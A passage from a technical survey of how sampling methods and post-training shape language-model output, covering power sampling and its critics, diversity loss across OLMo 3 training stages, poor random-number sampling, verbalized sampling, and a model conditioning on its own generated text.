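where $Z_t$ is the share kept at step $t$. The texts that gain most are those that pass through places where the sampler removed a lot. Anyone who wanted to avoid the distortion could draw plain samples and discard every text that contains a forbidden token. The surviving texts would keep their original proportions, but few long texts would survive.

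Top-p at 0.9 always keeps at least 90% of the probability, so it multiplies a text's probability by at most 1.11 per token. Top-k has no such limit, and in the example it multiplies the probability of the texts beginning with "a" by five at the second token. Kempton and Burrell report a large distortion for top-k and temperature and a much smaller one for top-p. They claim this distortion entirely explains why top-k does worse than top-p when text is judged on both quality and variety.

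The usual explanation is that a fixed number of candidates is too many in some contexts and too few in others. The two explanations overlap, because fixing the number of candidates also makes the share of probability kept vary so much. But one suggests choosing the candidates better, while the other suggests dividing the probability among them better. Even top-p's small boosts, of up to 1.11 per token, can multiply to a factor of about 38,000 over 100 tokens.

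### Calibrating entropy without losing variety

When base models continue their own text, their entropy climbs above their log loss on human text. Lowering the temperature brings entropy down but raises the log loss. Braverman and colleagues proved that sharpening whole texts avoids this trade-off, and a little calculus shows why. If $P$ is the source of the human text, the log loss of the power distribution is

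$$L(\alpha)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)]+\log\sum_x Q(x)^\alpha$$

and its slope is

$$L'(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_\alpha}[-\log Q(x)]$$

At the $\alpha$ with the lowest log loss, the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal. The entropy of $Q_\alpha$ is the same expression as $L(\alpha)$, except that it averages over texts from $Q_\alpha$ instead of human texts. So at this $\alpha$ the entropy equals the log loss, which is the definition of calibration. The log loss also can't be higher than the unaltered model's, because that model, $\alpha=1$, was one of the options.

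Choosing a token-level temperature to minimise log loss doesn't have the same effect. It matches entropy to log loss only on human-written prefixes, because log loss can be measured only on those, whereas the drift happens on prefixes the model has generated itself.

For example, suppose real weather reports read "rain" half the time and "sun" or "sun again" a quarter of the time each. The toy model then has too much entropy:

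| | Log loss (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 1.61 | 1.76 |
| Best token-level temperature (0.74) | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| Best whole-text power ($\alpha$ about 3.8) | 1.50 | 1.50 |

This source suits whole-text sharpening unusually well, because the entropy of the real reports is also 1.50 bits. With a less suitable source, the two numbers in the last row would still be equal, but they would be higher than the source's entropy.

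Nobody can apply this method directly to a real model, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Working one token at a time doesn't help, because $\zeta$ is also a sum over every continuation.

The future-entropy adjustment by Cao and colleagues replaces that sum with a quantity that a network might learn to predict. It multiplies each token's sharpened probability by $e^{-a\hat H}$, where $a$ corresponds to $\alpha-1$ and $\hat H$ is the predicted entropy of everything that follows. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, this factor nearly equals $\zeta$ if the prediction is accurate. Even at $\alpha=2$, the approximation works fairly well for the toy model, where "rain" is the first token 39% of the time instead of the exact 42%.

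Their guarantee assumes a black-box training method that can fit predictors of future entropy with low error on new texts. With such a method, the number of computations grows polynomially, rather than exponentially as in the exact sum. They don't show that any existing training method is accurate enough.

### Power sampling by repeated revision

Karan and Du took a different route and revised finished text. They used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which physicists devised in 1953 for sampling from a distribution whose probabilities are known only up to a constant factor. With $\alpha=4$, their procedure works as follows:

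1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The program picks a position at random anywhere in the text so far, keeps everything before it, and has the model rewrite the rest at the same temperature.
3. It compares the new text $x'$ with the old text $x$ and accepts the new one with probability

$$A=\min\left\{1,\;\left(\frac{Q(x')}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

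4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block and the program starts revising again, until the text ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

Here $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that a rewrite turns $x$ into $x'$. The formula uses only the ratio of two texts' probabilities, so the sum over all texts cancels out. In the weather example with $\alpha=2$, if the program always rewrites the whole document by plain sampling, the formula simplifies to $Q(x')/Q(x)$. The program then always accepts a change from "sun" to "rain", but accepts the reverse only $0.30/0.36$, or 83%, of the time.

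If the program makes enough attempts, its texts follow the power distribution. Long texts can require an astronomical number of attempts, but Karan and Du stop at ten per block. Building the text up gradually is meant to give each round of revisions a reasonable starting point.

They tested three models: Qwen2.5-7B, a mathematical version of it, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is already post-trained. For comparison, they trained each model on competition mathematics with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions). These are the percentages of correct answers:

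| Model and test | Plain | Temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
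| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beat the low temperature in all nine cases, but the low temperature alone produced most of the improvement over plain sampling, including 19 of the 25 points that the mathematical Qwen model gained on MATH500. GRPO scored higher than power sampling for both Qwen models on mathematics, the subject of their GRPO training, while power sampling did better on programming. Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO, 60 points for Phi on HumanEval, means little because GRPO training had made that model worse. GPQA has only 198 questions, so chance alone can shift a score by about 3 points.

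Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. On MATH500, when each method had several attempts at a problem and needed only one correct answer, power sampling solved more problems than GRPO. With many attempts, it solved about as many as ordinary sampling. But it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

### Faster versions

Ji and colleagues avoid repeated revision by estimating $\zeta$ directly. At each decision, their program takes the eight likeliest candidates, has the model write eight trial continuations of each, and averages $Q(c)^{\alpha-1}$ over them. In practice it does this for blocks of tokens. It also corrects the bias from dividing one estimate by another. Without the correction, accuracy fell by about 4% on average. With the mathematical Qwen model on MATH500, the method scored 75.8% and took 0.22 minutes per problem, while Karan and Du's scored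 74.8% and took 2.5 minutes. Taking the most common answer from 16 ordinary attempts scored higher than both, at 78.9%.

Azizi and colleagues' Power-SMC, another method from 2026, generates many partial texts in parallel. It weights each one according to the power distribution, and occasionally duplicates those with high weights and drops those with low ones.

Zhou and colleagues kept Karan and Du's procedure but changed where the rewriting starts. If the approach of a 600-token solution is set at token 10, a position chosen at random falls within the first ten tokens less than 2% of the time. Their program is more likely to start at positions where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped, on the theory that the solution could continue in several ways from there. When they had a model rewrite solutions from the positions with the largest jumps, 63% of the final answers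 were distinct, compared with 47% for the smallest jumps. On MATH500, the change raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 67.4% to 71.9%.

### Do the gains come from the power distribution?

In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that Karan and Du's procedure, Ji and colleagues' method and Power-SMC don't really sample from the power distribution when limited to a practical amount of computation. They attribute the methods' gains to likelihood-guided search, which keeps the candidates with the highest probability and discards the rest.

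They argue in part that whole passages differ enormously in probability. With $\alpha=4$, Ji and colleagues' method cubes the probability of each trial continuation. If two continuations differ by 10 nats in log-probability, their cubes differ by a factor of about $10^{13}$, so the largest of the eight cubes nearly determines their average. For the same reason, Karan and Du's program accepts almost any likelier text and rejects almost any less likely one. In runs of 400 attempts at high $\alpha$, it got stuck on high-probability texts instead of moving between different ones. When Power-SMC wrote 64 texts in parallel, most of the weight fell on about eight of them within 64 tokens, and the final 64 had only six distinct beginnings.

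Talwar and colleagues then tested search without any power distribution. One version wrote 16 answers at a temperature of 1/4 and kept the one with the highest average log probability per token. Another ranked 16 partial answers every 64 tokens, kept the top four and duplicated them. They also trained models towards the power distribution itself, using the original model's log probability as the reward. They call this Power-RLOO. These are their scores on MATH500, in percent:

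| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best of 16 complete answers | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best 4 of 16, every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

On mathematics, repeated selection scored within a point of Power-SMC for all three models, but on GPQA it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower. Power-RLOO gave the best results for one model, including 41.0% on GPQA, but did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 for another. Talwar and colleagues write that choosing the best of 16 complete answers beat even Power-RLOO on GPQA, but in their own results Power-RLOO scored higher for both models that finished training.

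With the Qwen base model, Power-RLOO collapsed into very short answers. The power distribution can heavily favour such answers. Suppose a model stops immediately once in a million times and otherwise writes 200 tokens, choosing each from two equally likely options. With $\alpha=4$, the empty text gets a weight of $10^{-24}$, while all the long texts together get about $10^{-181}$. Sampling from the power distribution would almost always return the empty text, whereas sampling at a temperature of 1/4 almost never would.

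The collapse is strong evidence that Power-SMC wasn't sampling from the power distribution when it answered 70.6% of the problems correctly with the same model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because this kind of training can settle on one kind of likely text and neglect others. The training loss equals the distance from the power distribution minus an unknown constant, so it can show that a model is getting closer but not how far away it still is.

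If the power distribution itself were responsible, results should depend on the exact value of $\alpha$, and more faithful sampling should produce better answers. The evidence on both points is mixed. In Karan and Du's experiments, accuracy hardly changed once $\alpha$ was above 2, and the probabilities of Power-SMC's texts barely differed between 1.5 and 4, but Ji and colleagues found lower accuracy at 8 than at 4 or 5. On faithfulness, Power-RLOO's uneven results favour the search explanation, but the benefit of Ji and colleagues' bias correction counts against it.

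Zhou and colleagues' results rule out only the simplest kind of search as an explanation. The researchers let ordinary sampling generate as many tokens as their own method used, then chose the complete answer with the highest average log probability. Their method scored higher in all six comparisons with plain sampling and in five of six with low-temperature sampling. But a program that revisits important decisions and keeps likelier texts should also search better, so both explanations predict this result.

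A more decisive test would run Karan and Du's procedure twice with the same number of tokens, once with the proper acceptance rule and once with a rule that always keeps the likelier text. If both runs were equally accurate, sampling from the power distribution would have no accuracy advantage over searching for likelier text. Talwar and colleagues compared the acceptance behaviour of a greedy rule like this with that of the original rule, but didn't report the accuracy of either.

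## How does post-training change the spread of samples?

Temperature, truncation and power sampling adjust a model's probabilities only while it generates text. Post-training changes the network itself, so even sampling without these adjustments draws from a different distribution. Samples from a base model can be used to estimate, with some error, how often each kind of text occurs in its pretraining data, but this doesn't work after post-training, which has a different target.

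### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

Post-training often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model on them with the same log loss as before. The target is now the distribution of answers in these demonstrations. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if each prompt has only one demonstration, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. A real network trained on millions of prompts gives answers probabilities well below 1, but it still learns whatever the demonstrations have in common.

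Post-training can also make a model's answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's answers can start out less or more varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to it in both cases.

In the next stage, people or other models compare pairs of answers. Developers usually fit a reward model, a network that gives preferred answers higher scores, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, a program can supply the reward by checking whether an answer is correct. None of these methods trains the model to reproduce the frequencies in any collection of texts.

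### How a reward reweights the base model

Write $Q$ for the model before this training, $\pi$ for the model after it, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,Q)$$

The second term penalises the model for moving away from $Q$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective is also equal to $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where

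$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,Q(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the best possible model is exactly $\pi^*$. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{Q(a)}{Q(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the first. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the reward gap between the answers is the logarithm of the odds, $\log(55/45)$, or about 0.2. With $\beta=1$, the trained model also gives the first answer 55% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty and raises that share to 88% at $\beta=0.1$ and 98% at $\beta=0.05$.

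If two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the base model, whatever $\beta$ is. A correct solution that was nine times rarer than another remains nine times rarer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with a weak KL penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, the target distribution itself tends to concentrate. Reversing the direction of the penalty doesn't generally prevent this.

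With no penalty, a model gets the highest expected reward by giving only the best answers. If several answers tie for best, always giving the same one scores as well as alternating between them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a model gets more reward for outcomes it rarely produces.

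The narrowing can affect how a model responds to explicit instructions as well as its default answers. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to always favour the same side in everyday dilemmas between two values, such as individual choice and group loyalty. When trained on demonstrations, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also became worse at arguing from the other side when prompted to. The researchers made the training one-sided on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of this ability deployed models have lost.

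In principle, dividing the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ out of $\pi^*$ would recover the base model's probabilities. But that requires knowing the reward of every answer, and real training stops before it reaches $\pi^*$.

### Where OLMo 3 loses variety

To find out which stage reduces variety, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared thirteen versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters. The developers of OLMo 3 release the model after each stage of three training lines:

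- The Think line learns from about 2.3 million reasoning texts written by two other models, then from preferences and then from rewards.
- The Instruct line starts from the Think model after its demonstrations, and goes through the same three kinds of training. Its 2.2 million demonstrations come from more sources and leave out the reasoning.
- The RL-Zero line trains the base model directly on rewards.

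Each model answered prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. It wrote 16 answers per prompt. Karouzos and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding and measured the average distance between pairs, ignoring the Think models' reasoning. The table shows how much each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

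| Line | Demonstrations | Preferences | Rewards | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference training removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little left. Training on the Instruct demonstrations also restored a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think demonstrations had removed, so the same kind of training can either narrow or widen a model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The breadth of the sources is a plausible reason, but the two sets of demonstrations also differ in format and content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

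RL-Zero kept most of its diversity even though it was trained without a KL penalty. This is consistent with the formula, which describes where training would end, because the RL-Zero models were still far from always giving a rewarded answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

The samples lost variety in meaning more than in wording. For story prompts, the Think model's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between the stories' embeddings, which reflects differences in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge still chose stories from both the Think and Instruct lines over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

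Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so for tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop remained among correct answers alone. The share was 83% for following precise formatting instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming tasks and under 10% for another. Post-training can therefore make code less varied mostly by removing buggy programs, while on other tasks it also removes correct answers.

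Losing alternative answers matters when people sample several answers and take the most common one. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed both got about 49% right in one attempt. Voting over 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's.

All these answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. These settings narrow even the base model's text, so the percentages don't measure the losses under plain sampling. The percentages also come from a single model family.

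### Larger models write more uniform stories

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. One might expect variety to increase with size in both, since a larger model has learned more about the world. The researchers compared matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). Every story began with "Once upon a time". A language model labelled each story for eight attributes, such as its setting, genre and main character's name, and the researchers measured variety by averaging the entropies of the labels.

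The entropy rose with size in base models and fell with size in tuned ones. Having the tuned model brainstorm first, or write several different stories in one reply, increased variety, but its output always remained less varied than the base model's. Entropy also still fell with size, except that Llama's stayed roughly flat when it wrote several stories at once. Springer and colleagues credit an earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, with first reporting this trend.

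They attribute the trend with size to larger models fitting narrow demonstrations more closely. In their own training runs, models with a lower log loss on new text similar to the demonstrations wrote less varied stories, and adding more demonstrations reduced variety further. These results support the explanation, but the published Llama and Qwen models also went through preference training, so the trend may have more than one cause.

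Springer and colleagues propose a remedy that separates choosing a subject from writing about it. During pretraining, they put a short list of topics, characters and events before each document. During fine-tuning, the model is still given such lists but isn't trained to predict them, which should preserve the spread of subjects it learned in pretraining. After training, the model generates a list before each answer. For stories, this closed about 85% of the diversity gap in a model with 2.5 billion parameters. The method can't help existing models that were pretrained without the lists.

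### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to the people who compare answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward includes a bonus for text that the base model finds likely:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log Q(y\mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the actual quality of the answer and $\alpha$ the strength of the preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They also include a noise term, which doesn't affect the result. Putting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

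$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;Q(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, this is the power distribution over whole texts, with exponent $\gamma$. Suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in the base model. These become 66%, 24% and 11% with $\gamma=2$, and 92%, 7% and 1% with $\gamma=5$. Raters' mild preference for familiar jokes can therefore remove most of the alternatives, even if the reward model learns those preferences perfectly.

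To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Answers to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

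The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is less certain. Of two equally correct answers, the more probable one may also be clearer or better organised, and therefore more helpful. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, whereas the formula for $\gamma$ needs the total for the whole answer, so they can't be put into it directly.

Typicality bias among raters can't explain all the narrowing either, because OLMo 3's Think line lost most of its diversity before any preference training. But the bias may well add to the effect of narrow demonstrations, especially in a model like OLMo 3 Instruct that still has some variety when preference training begins.

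### Asking for a random number

Requests for random numbers test the spread of samples more cleanly than requests for stories, because we know what the right distribution is. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) made 200 separate calls to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for each kind of random-number request, at a temperature of 1.

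When asked for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. For a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls, and for a coin flip, it answered heads 85% of the time.

The model did no better when the prompt stated the probabilities. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it always answered A. Swapping the two numbers made it always answer B, so the instruction affected which answer the model gave but didn't make it vary its answers.

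For some targets, the top two scores differed by 14 nats or more. A 14-nat gap would produce a 70/30 split only at a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

When Jang and colleagues asked the same model to describe the distribution, it was nearly always right. Averaged over five tasks, the statistical distance between its output and the target was 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities or a list of examples, compared with 0.52 for separate draws. The prompt had stated the target, so describing it took little more than copying. A harder test used survey questions whose results were not in the prompt. Asking for the distribution of answers gave a distance of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 for pooling answers from simulated respondents.

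Human habits explain part of this behaviour. Ansari (2026) cites surveys in which 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit from 0 to 9, so even a perfect model of human text would not choose evenly, though 28% is far below 97%. Ordinary rewards can't correct the excess because they score one answer at a time, and no single number is more random than another, so "7" remains a good answer however often the model gives it.

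### Base and tuned models compared

Counting answers from a few hundred calls gives only a rough estimate of a model's probabilities. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculated them directly for models whose weights are public. The chain rule gives the probability of answering 17, for instance, as the product of the probabilities of its tokens and the probability of stopping there. Ansari added the probabilities of each number written with and without a leading space, then rescaled the totals to sum to 1 over all valid numbers.

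In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned one was further from uniform. These are the statistical distances for numbers from 1 to 30, where the largest possible distance is 0.967:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Base favourite | Tuned favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
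| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned Gemma model answered 17 almost every time. Truncation had little effect on such results, since top-p at 0.95 typically increased the distance by only 0.035. Tuned models also avoided round numbers. When picking a number from 1 to 100, base models chose multiples of 10 about 92% as often as a uniform draw would, while tuned models almost never chose them.

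Typicality bias alone doesn't explain these favourites. If tuning only raised the base model's probabilities to a power, the favourite would stay the same and become more dominant, but it stayed the same in only 3 of the 15 pairs. Before tuning, Gemma was slightly less likely to pick 17 than a uniform random choice would be. Some other part of the training must have favoured particular numbers, perhaps the demonstrations or a preference for answers that look random.

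Part of the difference may come from the prompts, though. Ansari gave base models two worked examples to continue, and gave tuned models a direct request and the start of an answer. When a model's choices are nearly uniform, its most likely number is only slightly ahead of the others, so a different prompt could easily change which number that is.

Jang and colleagues found the same tendency when models sampled from a stated distribution, even in a version of Mistral that its developers describe as tuned without human preference rewards. In OLMo 2, the average distance from the target distribution rose after every stage of tuning, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on demonstrations, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after training on rewards. Further pretraining on code didn't have this effect on a Qwen model. Jang and colleagues also kept the prompt the same and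 added the weight changes from tuning to the base model. The error grew as they added more of the change, which is good evidence that tuning itself causes much of the problem.

### Why a list is closer than separate calls

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions, including a biased coin and the normal distribution. Each model produced the draws once as a single long list and once in 1,000 separate calls. The researchers tested whether the draws were compatible with the target distribution.

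When each sample came from a separate call, 10 of the 11 models failed the test on every distribution. When the models wrote the samples as a list, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions and the best on 40%. The test is strict, since a coin that should land heads 70% of the time fails if the observed share of heads is off by about 4 points. The lists were clearly closer to the target distributions than the separate calls were.

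Separate calls with the same prompt all sample from the same distribution. If a model asked to flip a coin gives heads 85% of the time, more calls bring the observed share of heads closer to 85%. When the model instead writes a list of flips in one response, each flip depends on the earlier ones. After a run of heads, the model can give tails a higher probability, which partly offsets its bias toward heads.

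As a list gets longer, the model conditions on more of its own output, and Zhao and colleagues found that drift eventually outweighs this correction. A list can also have the right proportions without being random. "Heads, tails, heads, tails" is half heads and half tails, but the next entry is predictable, and a model could write the list by greedy decoding, which uses no randomness. An ordinary random-number generator is more reliable for draws that have to be independent.

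### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues use the same advantage of lists to get more varied answers. In their method, verbalized sampling, the prompt asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee. A collapsed model returns the most likely joke when asked for one, but when asked for five it returns a likely list, which contains different jokes.

Zhang and colleagues found that in creative writing, asking a model for several answers with their probabilities made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time, and recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity. They also asked Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten attempts, the probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a public collection of web text (KL divergence 0.12). When asked directly for a state,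 the model kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

These results count against the broader conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that changes at generation time cannot solve the problem on their own. Karouzos and colleagues tested only one such change, suppressing the reasoning of Think models, and it didn't restore diversity. Verbalized sampling may not need the probabilities, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking for a list of answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers without probabilities and 87% with them. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92% and 94%. Most of the benefit probably comes from asking for several answers at once.

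### Training a model to sample what it states

If post-training causes much of the lack of variety in samples, more training might fix it. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) used log loss to train models to match known distributions, such as equal chances for each number from 1 to 10. The models also gave more varied answers to kinds of request that the training had not covered.

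Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used rewards instead, with a Qwen2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model produces 64 answers. The reward for an answer $x$ is

$$A=2\big(q(x)-\hat p(x)\big)$$

where $q(x)$ is its target probability and $\hat p(x)$ the share of the other 63 answers that are the same. Suppose a coin should land heads 70% of the time, but 60 of the 64 answers are heads. Each "heads" then gets a reward of −0.47 and each "tails" gets +0.50, so training shifts probability towards tails. Giving all 64 answers a single score for how well they match the target would teach the model nothing, because the training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each.

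Arabi and colleagues measured the distance from the target beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. The medians were:

| Test | Before | After | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributions used in training | 0.477 | 0.101 | 79% |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 | 67% |
| New families of distributions | 0.589 | 0.376 | 36% |

The first two rows leave out Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes. On the new families, the best method without training closed 19% of the gap, even though its temperature was tuned for each target using the right answer. Verbalized sampling closed 12%, because this small model often gave the wrong probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models benefit more from verbalized sampling, so it might do better with a larger model.

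Training with log loss on the same targets did slightly worse on new families, though it was more accurate on new parameters. It also lowered the model's score by 10 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 23 points on a test of following instructions. The reward method hardly changed either score.

In a separate experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on opinion surveys and on draws of coloured balls from an urn. This closed 61% to 72% of the gap on a book-preference task that wasn't in the training, but lowered the model's MMLU score by about 2 points. All the targets had a limited set of outcomes with a known probability for each. Stories and jokes have no such set, so applying the method to them would first require deciding which texts count as similar and how often each kind should appear.

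## What does a model make of its own earlier words?

The people who write a language model's training text often include information that the model lacks, but the sampler that chooses the words of its output adds no information about the world. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* that this difference helps to make chatbots overconfident, because training teaches a model to treat the text so far as information about the world, whether it came from a person or from the sampler.

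In the essay, nostalgebraist imagines a document that begins with a physics professor introducing an obscure field, invented for the example. The professor writes that the state of the art in simulating certain plasmas is a method called NPsM. A reader who has never heard of NPsM can still conclude that the rest of the document will treat it as the best method, and that it probably is the best. A commenter objected that researchers often promote their own methods, and nostalgebraist accepted this as a flaw in the example but not in the argument.

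A model that draws such conclusions predicts the rest of the document better, so training rewards drawing them on every kind of text. During sampling, however, no professor has checked what the model writes. If the model had no information about the best method, it invents the name, and treating that name as a fact makes its later statements worse.

nostalgebraist expects post-training to strengthen the effect. Developers train chatbots to write like a reliable expert, and experts seldom write "whoops, I was wrong" halfway through an explanation. It is also harder to teach a model to admit ignorance than to teach it correct answers. For correct answers, the people who write the demonstrations need to know only the truth, whereas for "I don't know" they also need to know what the model knows.

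The essay reports no experiments, and it has to be reconciled with a result that seems to contradict it. A perfect model of its training text treats its own words as evidence. After sampling "Legend says", it gives a wrong date a higher probability, yet it still produces documents in the same proportions as in the training text. A simple urn example shows how this updating can be both correct and misleading.

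### An urn that learns from itself

Put one white ball and one black ball in an urn. Draw a ball at random, then return it with another ball of the same colour. Count white as "yes" and black as "no". After $n$ draws, of which $k$ were yes, the chance that the next draw is yes is

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The formula is also the best way to predict a coin of unknown bias, if every bias from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start. Suppose the predictor reads the results of a real coin that gives yes 70% of the time. After a thousand results, its probability of yes will almost certainly be within five points of 70%, so it has learned a fact about the coin.

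Now let the predictor read its own draws. It begins at one half. If the first draw is yes, the chance of another yes rises to 2/3, and after two yeses it is 3/4. The probability of ten yeses in a row is

$$\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac34\times\cdots\times\frac{10}{11}=\frac1{11},$$

compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin. Every number of yeses from 0 to 10 is in fact equally likely. As a run gets longer, its share of yeses settles down, but each run settles on a different value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One run in five settles above 80%, and one in five below 20%.

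The average over many runs stays at one half. After three yeses in four draws, for example, the chance of yes is 2/3. Another yes would raise it to 5/7 and a no would lower it to 4/7. The average of these, weighted by their chances of 2/3 and 1/3, is again 2/3, so the predictor's own next draw leaves its probability unchanged on average.

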